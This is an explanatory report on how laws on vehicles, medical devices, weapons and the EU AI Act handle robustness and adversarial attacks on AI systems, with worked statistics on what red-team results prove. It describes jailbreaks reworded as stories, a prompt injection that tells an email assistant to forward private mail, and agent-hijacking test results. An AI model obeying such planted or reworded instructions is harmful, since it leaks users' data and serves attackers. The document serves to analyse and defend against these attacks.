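# Laws on AI safety and resistance to adversarial attacks: what they require and what they leave out

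## Adversarial attacks and the kinds of legal duty

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail, misbehave or leak information by manipulating its inputs, training data or components. AI safety law is a looser term for the rules that require people who build, sell or use AI systems to keep them from doing harm. Some of these rules are older than modern machine learning and apply to cars, medical devices or weapons regardless of the software inside them. Others, most of them from 2023 or later, mention AI explicitly, but only some of those address attackers. Understanding these rules requires some knowledge of what attacks look like and how engineers measure resistance to them.

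### Four kinds of attack

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not have. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) catalogues these openings for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its taxonomy, numbered AI 100-2, sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

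An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. In the usual example, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a classifier of the kind a self-driving car relies on misread them, though any human driver would still have recognized the signs. Using such an input is also called evasion, and it happens outside laboratories. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face-recognition service that American state agencies used to check benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks. Evasion does not always take much mathematics, since the people behind these attempts wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else.

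Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants material in the training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Spam filters are a familiar target because they keep learning from incoming mail. Around 2016, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to shift what its filter had learned, so that later malicious messages would get through. Models trained on text from the open web are similarly exposed, since anyone can publish there.

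A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, if a chatbot refuses to give dangerous instructions, the user might reword the request, perhaps as a scene in a story, until the chatbot complies. The attacker is the system's user, and the person at risk is usually someone else.

The user is more likely to be the victim in prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read and so diverts it from the user's task. For example, an office worker might ask an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, one of which, from a stranger, tells the assistant to forward private mail to an outside address. The weakness is in the design of language models, which receive instructions and data as one stream of text with no dependable marker to separate them. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to a decades-old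 flaw in database software. The damage depends on what the system can do. An assistant that only writes summaries will write a bad summary, but an agent (a system that acts through tools, for instance by sending mail or running code) may carry out the stranger's instruction.

Some attackers try to extract information from a model rather than make it give a wrong answer. They may be able to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, or build a close copy of the model, by querying it many times.

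### Accident and attack

A diagnostic model may start making mistakes when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different from those the model was trained on. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) uses a change of this kind to illustrate accidental failure. If a fraudster instead retouched an image to obtain a false diagnosis, the hospital might see the same wrong output, but the cause would be an attack.

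Engineers tend to use the word "robustness" for how well a system keeps working as intended, both when conditions change and when someone attacks it. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the word means little until one specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances it should withstand. In their example, protection against attack is crucial for a self-driving car but not necessarily relevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Official texts separate accidents from attacks in different ways. The NIST taxonomy excludes accidental flaws, while Article 15 of the EU AI Act puts accidents under "robustness" and attacks under "cybersecurity".

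Testing a model on a representative sample gives a fairly good estimate of how often it will fail by accident, but an attacker searches for an input on which the model fails and then reuses it. A model that is right about 99.9% of ordinary photographs can still be wrong about nearly every photograph that an attacker has prepared. A duty to test for ordinary faults, however strict, therefore gives little assurance about attacks.

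### How engineers measure resistance

For a model that sorts things into classes, the simplest measure of robustness is accuracy under attack. If a model classifies 960 of 1,000 test images correctly, but only 610 after an attacker alters them, its accuracy has fallen from 96% to 61%. The smaller the drop, the more robust the model. However, the result holds only for the attack tested, and defences in this field have often failed against new attacks. Vassilev and colleagues recount how one pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how another team broke 13 published defences by designing attacks to suit each one. Nolte and colleagues point out that the same model can also look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another.

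Chatbots and agents need a different measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that succeed in a given test. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, describes tests of agents running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents worked in simulated offices and banks, where the material they read contained planted instructions. The strongest attack already known hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI then brought in red-teamers, people who test a system by trying to make it fail, to develop new attacks against this particular model. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held back for testing. The model is long out of date, but the results still show that the measured success rate can depend heavily on which attacks the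 testers use.

Certified robustness avoids dependence on any one attack. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the output stays the same for every change to the input up to a stated size. In symbols, a model f has a certificate of radius r at the input x if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for an image often the square root of the summed squares of the changes to its pixels. The proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. One way to obtain it, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times over and takes the answer that the model gives most often. Another, formal verification, checks the network's arithmetic directly. Smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs and costs accuracy on ordinary ones, and verification becomes too expensive as networks grow.

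The larger difficulty is defining the size of a change. A sticker may alter a few pixels so strongly that the change exceeds r, and then the proof does not apply. It is even harder to define a small change to a written request, because one added word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For jailbreaks and prompt injection, testers therefore mostly count how many attacks succeed.

### What 300 failed attacks show

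Suppose a tester attacks an email assistant 300 times and never succeeds. Let p be the chance that a single attempt works, and assume for now that p is the same every time and that the attempts are independent. The chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of 300 would come up less than one time in twenty. That is what it means to say that the test supports an upper bound of 1% per attempt at 95% confidence. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.)

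One per cent sounds safe. But an attacker who can send one email can send 500, and at 1% per attempt the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993,

which is about 99%. The true rate may of course be far lower, or zero; 300 attempts cannot tell. To hold an attacker with 500 tries to a 1% chance overall, p would have to be about 0.002%, and a tester would need roughly 149,000 attempts without a success to support that figure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) contains a more general theorem. For a fixed way of scoring harm and a fixed limit on the number of trials, if the true rate of harm is low enough, a result of zero is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts.

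Even the 1% bound holds only for further attempts of the kind the tester made, and attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those. The 300 failures set no bound on the success rate of someone who studies the assistant, sees what fails and writes something new. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% is an example. Attempts also don't all have the same chance of success. When CAISI repeated its attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, success would have been all but certain, so the tasks presumably differed a good deal in difficulty. Persistence also worked in a later public contest, which CAISI describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 250,000 attempts produced at least one success against each of 13 leading models.

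This calculation is often hard to apply to published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits selected zero or near-zero results from developers' own reports and finds that they count different things. OpenAI's figure covers repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counts tasks, with 30 tries at each, and Google's Gemini report counts a challenge as solved if any try succeeds, with the number of tries ranging from 5 to 30. None of these counts can simply replace the 300 in the calculation above, and a "0%" reported without the number of attempts supports no bound.

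### Four duties

To address adversarial attacks, a legislature can require companies to test their systems, mitigate the risks, report what happens, submit to outside checks, or do any combination of these.

A company can comply with a law that requires only testing and still sell a product that does badly in the tests. The maker of the email assistant, for example, could learn that four attacks in five succeed and sell it anyway. What the duty requires also depends on details that a statute may leave open, such as how skilled the testers must be, how many attempts they must make and whether they may adapt their attacks.

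A duty to mitigate requires the company to reduce the risk. The law may set the required level as a figure, but more often it uses a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" and leaves regulators, standards bodies or courts to decide the level. A company can reduce the risk without making the model itself more resistant to attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe designs that assume some injected instructions will get through and limit what a hijacked system can reach. An email assistant, for example, might be able to read everything but need its owner's approval before it sends anything.

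A law can require a company to report before an incident, by publishing its safety plan or test results, or afterwards, by notifying an authority. If only injury or serious damage triggers the notice, the company doesn't have to report a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not), although an engineer at a rival firm could learn as much from it as from an incident that did cause harm.

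Outside checks exist because a company that tests its own product also chooses the attacks, the number of attempts and the definition of success. An auditor or a public authority may inspect the company's records, repeat its tests or, in the strictest version, decide whether the product can go on sale. A reviewer who sees only the company's written summary is unlikely to catch a weak test.

### Rules before harm, liability after it

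An authority can enforce any of the four duties without waiting for a victim. A company that skipped a compulsory test has broken the law even if nobody ever attacked its product. A liability case starts only when someone who has suffered a loss sues. The claimant generally has to prove the damage, a fault or a defect, and a causal link between them. A court decides in hindsight whether the company should have done more.

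The prospect of damages also influences companies before any harm occurs, and lawmakers don't need to foresee the attack when drafting liability law. Liability works poorly when the victim cannot trace the loss. A person whose assistant leaked a file because of a hidden instruction may have seen only a normal-looking summary. The attacker, who is most to blame, may be impossible to find, and a very large loss may exceed what the developer can pay. Rules that apply beforehand avoid these problems, but they burden companies whose products would never have hurt anyone, and they go out of date as attacks change. Most legal systems use both, and in many a claimant can cite a broken safety rule as evidence of fault.

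### From statute to promise

A binding requirement is a duty that a public authority or a court can enforce. The table starts with instruments that normally create such duties for companies and ends with those that do not.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Fines, orders or lawsuits, as the statute provides |
| Regulation | An agency, under powers from a statute | Much the same, if the agency stayed within its powers |
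| Executive order | A head of government, such as the US president | Usually nothing directly, since the order instructs government agencies |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Nothing, unless a law or a contract refers to the standard |
| Code of practice | An authority, an industry or both | Usually no penalty, but a harder time proving compliance with the law behind the code |
| Voluntary commitment | The company itself | Bad publicity, and legal trouble if the promise misled customers |

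The names of legal instruments can mislead. In the European Union, a "regulation", such as the EU AI Act, is legislation that applies directly in every member state. Its articles are binding, but Nolte and colleagues note that its recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the front, are not strictly binding. An American executive order can bind companies if it draws on a power that a statute gave the president, but the next president can revoke it.

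Standards are voluntary on their own, but they are the instrument most likely to change position on the scale. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and cited it in the Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A company may choose another route, but it must then provide its own evidence that it meets those requirements. The NIST taxonomy has no such backing. A footnote near its beginning disclaims any force of law, so an American company breaks no rule merely by not reading it.

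## Before AI statutes: safety law for vehicles, medical devices and weapons

A company that puts a machine-learning model into a car, a medical scanner or a missile takes on the legal duties that come with that product, whether or not those duties mention AI. Legislators wrote most of these duties with mechanical faults in mind and added cybersecurity when the products began to connect to networks. Adversarial examples don't fit neatly into either category, because they can cause a model to make errors without any part failing or anyone gaining unauthorized access.

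Two cases help show how far the older law reaches. Someone could put tape on a stop sign so that a car's camera reads it as a speed limit sign, or alter a chest scan so that diagnostic software misses a tumour. Does anyone have to test for such attacks beforehand, or report them afterwards?

### Crash reports in the United States

The main American reporting duty for automated driving comes from *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. The order binds only the companies on an attached list, which includes carmakers such as BMW and Ford and suppliers such as Nvidia. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in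 at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver keeps watching the road.

A company must report a crash within five days of hearing about it if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if someone died or was taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or anyone else outside a car was hit. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs a tow. Companies must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. The deadlines apply even if the company learns of the crash from a press report or lawsuit that it has not verified.

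Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which the agency wrote to justify the paperwork, explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's follow-up often began several days later. NHTSA now puts the total burden at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

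For the taped stop sign, everything depends on what the car hits.

| After misreading the sign, the car... | Report due |
|---|---|
| crosses the junction and touches nothing | None |
| hits a cyclist, injured or not | Within five days |
| is driverless and scrapes a post | By the 15th of the following month |
| is on driver assistance and dents another car; no air bag goes off and nobody goes to hospital | None |

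The duty to report applies whatever caused the crash. Companies must update some details of a five-day report, such as the damage and the car's movement before impact, but none of these details concerns tampering. The tape would probably appear only in the free-text narrative, and only if the company noticed it. Companies don't have to report a near miss unless NHTSA asks about it.

NHTSA can investigate a possible defect without waiting for a crash. Federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and a security flaw can be such a defect. In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet in a demonstration that injured nobody. It is harder to say whether a camera is defective if tape can fool it. Researchers have found inputs that fool nearly every image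 classifier they have tried, so a strict standard might make every camera-based system on the road defective.

No federal rule requires anyone to test automated vehicles against the tape attack. American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and none of those standards yet measures how well an automated system drives. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes two steps that NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, took on 30 July 2026. The agency exempted Zoox, a robotaxi company, from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers and rear visibility, subject to continuing oversight. It also announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather data for the first performance standards. A month earlier, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards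 For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the agency had withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. States may require their own permits, and California requires several.

### Approval before sale under the UN rules

In the European Union, Japan and many other places, a carmaker needs an authority's approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. One condition of approval is meeting *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rules on protection against cyberattack. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The United States and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement under which the regulation was made.

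Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management, which lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, it must then assess the risks, including those from suppliers and outside systems, protect the vehicle against them, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of the protections. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle itself or together with the manufacturer, concentrating on the risks rated high in the assessment. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer's own tests were inadequate. After the sale, the manufacturer must watch for attacks, fix serious weaknesses within a reasonable time and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation therefore covers testing, mitigation, reporting and outside checks, while few of the AI laws cover all four.

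The regulation less clearly covers the taped stop sign. It defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components", and the tape touches no component. The camera records the sign accurately and the software runs as built, so a manufacturer could reasonably argue that the failure is a weakness in driving ability, which other rules should address. But the regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system or a person. Its annex of threats also includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor. Tape on a sign affects a camera in roughly the same way, so the broader reading seems better. Even then, the regulation sets no numerical limit on how often an attack may succeed. Each authority chooses its own minimum levels and uploads them to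 a shared database, where other authorities can comment.

The UN's newer rules cover the driving itself. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted identical requirements for fully automated driving under two agreements, according to AFP's report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. A country that votes for a rule under the 1998 agreement must put it through its own rule-making process but need not adopt it. A forum official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, so in December 2026 they don't yet bind any manufacturer. Once in force, the regulation will apply in every country of the 1958 agreement that has not objected or opted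 out, under the procedure in a United Nations (2026) treaty notice.

A manufacturer will have to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News (2026), it must also run an audited safety management system throughout the system's life and prove that its test environments, including simulations, are credible. The Japanese co-chair said the drafts rely more on monitoring in service and on a "safety case" than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An auditor could ask why a safety case leaves out defaced signs, which are fairly common even without an attacker. But no rule specifies how many altered signs the manufacturer must test, or whether testers may adapt them to the system's camera.

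Officials are still working out what manufacturers must report under these rules. The earlier wording on cybersecurity incidents covered a safety-relevant electronic control unit (one of the car's onboard computers) that an attacker had compromised. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to extend this to any identified threat to such a unit, which would include near misses. The taped stop sign might still not be covered, since the tape leaves every control unit intact. On 15 October 2026 regulators and industry held a first workshop on applying the new texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and its counterpart under the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

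### The altered scan

American law asks more of a medical-device maker before sale than of a carmaker. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, applies to "cyber devices". These are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. Since 29 March 2023, a company that asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to market one has had to

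- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and supply updates and patches;
- list the software components in the device.

The FDA can refuse an application that lacks these things. A company that later breaches the duty commits a prohibited act under the same statute and can face court orders and prosecution. Devices already on the market in March 2023 are exempt unless the maker changes them enough to need a new application.

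Whether section 524B covers the altered scan depends partly on where the scan is altered. In 2019 Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues, with a hospital's permission, planted a small device in its radiology network and intercepted CT scans. They also showed that software could add or remove signs of lung cancer convincingly enough to deceive radiologists. An attack through the network is the kind Congress had in mind, and a maker can counter it with encryption and digital signatures. Those defences don't help when a fraudster retouches the image before it enters the system, because the software then receives a properly signed file containing a false image.

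The statute doesn't define "reasonable assurance" or name any particular test. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the device, and its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists evasion and data poisoning among the threats to consider. Guidance doesn't bind companies, but a maker that ignores it can expect questions from the FDA's reviewers, which delay a launch. Makers are therefore under pressure to test their devices against altered scans, though they have no enforceable legal duty to do so.

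The reporting rules for medical devices go further than the crash order. A manufacturer must report within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days when the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days.

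If a radiologist catches the missed tumour in time, the manufacturer may still have to report the near miss. These rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, so the manufacturer could argue that there was no malfunction because it never specified how the software would perform on forged images. That defence fails if the patient is seriously harmed, because a report is then required if the device contributed to the harm, even through poor design. A more practical obstacle to reporting is that nobody may notice the tampering, since months later the case looks like an ordinary software miss. The manufacturer's 30 days to report don't begin until it learns of the event.

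In the European Union, the AI Act treats cars and medical devices differently from each other and excludes military systems altogether.

### Weapons reviews

Military testers have long had to plan for enemies who paint decoys or jam signals. The oldest general duty to examine new weapons is in Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article applies to autonomous weapons just as it does to new kinds of shells. Reviewers have to consider, for instance, whether the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians, which they can hardly judge without test results.

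However, Article 36 lets each state decide how to test its weapons. It doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and it gives outsiders no right to see them. A government could approve a targeting system after trials in which nobody tried to deceive it. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, though American policy still requires legal reviews of new weapons.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is much more specific. It requires the armed forces to verify hardware and software thoroughly and to test weapons under realistic conditions. Weapons must work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures, and must be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small. If a weapon changes after testing, for example because it has continued to learn, the military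 must test it again. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the first version, from 2012, listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

The word "adapt" matters because attacks made for a particular system can succeed far more often than known ones, as they did in CAISI's tests. Trying only known attacks would satisfy a law that just requires "testing", but it would not satisfy Directive 3000.09, at least on paper. That makes the directive the most demanding text in this section on deliberate attack.

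The directive is also among the easiest rules to set aside, because it is an order from the Pentagon's leadership to its own staff. It applies to contractors through contract terms, and no court or outside regulator enforces it on behalf of the people a weapon might hit. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

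The text may also change soon. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the latest version. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since, which leaves the 2023 version in force. Other recent instructions emphasize speed. A memorandum on counter-drone weapons, summarized in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* (the Department of Defense has used the name Department of War since September 2025), directs reviewers to finish legal reviews generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information and to reuse earlier test data where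 they can. Reusing data saves time when the enemy's methods haven't changed, but reviewers can learn little from old results about how a weapon would perform against a new countermeasure.

### The dispute over a treaty

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention once somebody has activated them. Since the mid-2010s, governments have been discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that not all autonomous weapons use AI, and that many military drones are not autonomous in this sense.

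The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument and had around 100 supporters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the negotiations, and because the convention works by consensus, one objection would have been enough to block them. Russia's procedural objections had also forced several meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

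The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding text was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the compromise a missed opportunity. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC cites a resolution of October 2026 in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. That is more than the roughly 100 that wanted binding rules soon, presumably because voting for "an instrument" commits a government to less.

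Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that someone who activates one may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. The laws of war oblige an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, and the ICRC argues that unpredictable weapons make these duties hard to meet. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and on those that target people directly, with limits on the rest. The risk of deliberate deception strengthens the case for a treaty, because an enemy who works out what a targeting system looks for can hide from it, and might also draw its fire onto a bus or an ambulance. It could then be unclear who should be held responsible for the deaths. The UN human rights office adds that, without a prohibition, armed groups and criminal organisations could find these weapons increasingly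 easy to get.

Opponents reply that existing law already covers all this. International humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as to any others, and a commander who launches one indiscriminately commits a crime. In a 2018 working paper for the same talks, the United States also argued that autonomy can spare civilians, for instance by making strikes more accurate. Autonomy is militarily useful too, because a drone that can finish its mission alone keeps working when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. A state that gave this up would want to know that its enemies had done the same, but inspectors would struggle to find out because a software update can make a piloted drone autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, which also makes it hard to negotiate a ban.

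Some governments fit neither camp. In 2022, China proposed prohibiting a narrow class of weapons with features such as being impossible to stop once started. Ukraine, whose army fights under constant jamming, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine's position suggests that military need does not by itself rule out a treaty, though much would depend on which weapons the protocol prohibited.

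Existing law does apply, but its general rules, such as the ban on attacking civilians, don't specify how much deception a targeting system must withstand before an army may use it. Article 36 leaves that judgement to a government that wants the weapon and can keep its reasons secret. A treaty could set a common test. Its supporters make a much weaker case on how to verify compliance than on the harm itself, and they also have to decide how useful a treaty would be without the largest arms producers.

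The ban on anti-personnel mines offers evidence for both views. When talks under the same convention stalled in the 1990s, a group of states wrote their own treaty outside it in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. Most countries joined, and production and trade fell sharply. In 2025, while their neighbor Russia was at war, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate outside the convention if the experts fail to agree by 2028.

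## The European Union's robustness duty for high-risk systems, 2021 to 2026

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand accidents and attacks. It will cover most diagnostic software that could misread an altered scan, because the Act applies in full to medical devices. It won't cover a car that misreads a stop sign altered with tape, because for cars the Act only obliges the European Commission to take the same requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

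No company has to comply with Article 15 yet. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start two years later, but in July 2026, a few days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### From the proposal to the final text

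The Act's drafters began with a broader idea of robustness than they ended up with. In 2019, an expert group advising the Commission published ethics guidelines that included resilience against attack under "technical robustness and safety". A 2020 Commission white paper still listed attacks under robustness and accuracy. Nolte and colleagues, who traced this history, found that the 2021 proposal was the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to put attacks under cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the adopted Act keeps the broader idea, as it still includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use in technical robustness.

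The 2021 proposal already required high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, and it named data poisoning, adversarial examples and "model flaws" as threats. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council added model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component of the system, and confidentiality attacks, which extract training data or the model itself. They also expected providers to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, where the proposal had mentioned only prevention and control. They changed the requirement for accidental faults from "resilient" to "as resilient as possible". They didn't add a test or a minimum level of resistance.

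### What the five paragraphs require

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. Under Article 8, what is appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a defence that was adequate at launch can become inadequate once better ones are common. The Act defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues suggest that consistency could mean low variance, so that a robustness score would change little between measurements, but someone would still have to decide how much variance is acceptable.

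"Accuracy" also has a different meaning here than in machine learning, where it usually means the share of correct predictions. That share can be very misleading. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin-cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. If two people in a thousand have melanoma, an app that never detects it would score just as well. The Commission's request to the standards bodies therefore treats accuracy as the system's capability to perform its task. The provider has to choose the metrics, balance them against each other, pick the test data and set the pass mark. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or case law that clarifies what level of accuracy is appropriate.

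Paragraph 2 obliges the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but it does not mention cybersecurity. A benchmark for attacks could still fall under "any other relevant performance metrics", but the Commission has no clear duty to encourage one. Under paragraph 3, providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that they have tested.

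Paragraph 4, which covers accidents, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Accepted methods include backups and fail-safe plans. Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also control feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For instance, a hiring system that learns only from the people it recommended gets no data on whether the people it rejected would have done well.

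Paragraph 5 requires a system to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and risks and include, "where appropriate", measures against poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. A provider may leave out any of these measures if it can justify doing so. Nolte and colleagues defend some flexibility because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to each new defence.

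The duty to test high-risk systems comes from Article 9, on risk management, not from Article 15, which doesn't contain the word "test". Article 9 requires providers to test before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only from the makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

### Why the cause of a failure matters

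Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones. On this reading, the Act treats what engineers call adversarial robustness as cybersecurity. Specialists don't always use the terms this way. In a passage about paragraph 5, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards.

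The split affects how much a provider has to do. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that the standard for accidents is stricter. They think this may be because a provider has more control over its own faults than over what outsiders do. That is a fair reason not to blame a provider for every successful attack, but an attacker can repeat a failure on purpose, so the weaker wording applies where a single weakness may do the most damage.

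Paragraph 4 requires both technical measures and organisational ones, such as staff procedures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical measures. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must take both kinds to make sure they follow the instructions for use, which partly makes up for the lack of organisational measures in paragraph 5.

A provider can show that it meets the cybersecurity requirement with a certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, as far as the certificate covers it. That law's definition of a cyber threat includes both accidents and attacks, while the AI Act covers them in separate paragraphs. If a hospital sees a wrong diagnosis and nobody can tell whether a new scanner or a forger caused it, it isn't clear which paragraph the provider may have breached.

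### Who has to comply and who checks

The main duties apply to the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the EU market, wherever it is based. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment under existing law. It is also high-risk if its intended use is in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control. A system in this second category is exempt if its provider shows that it poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

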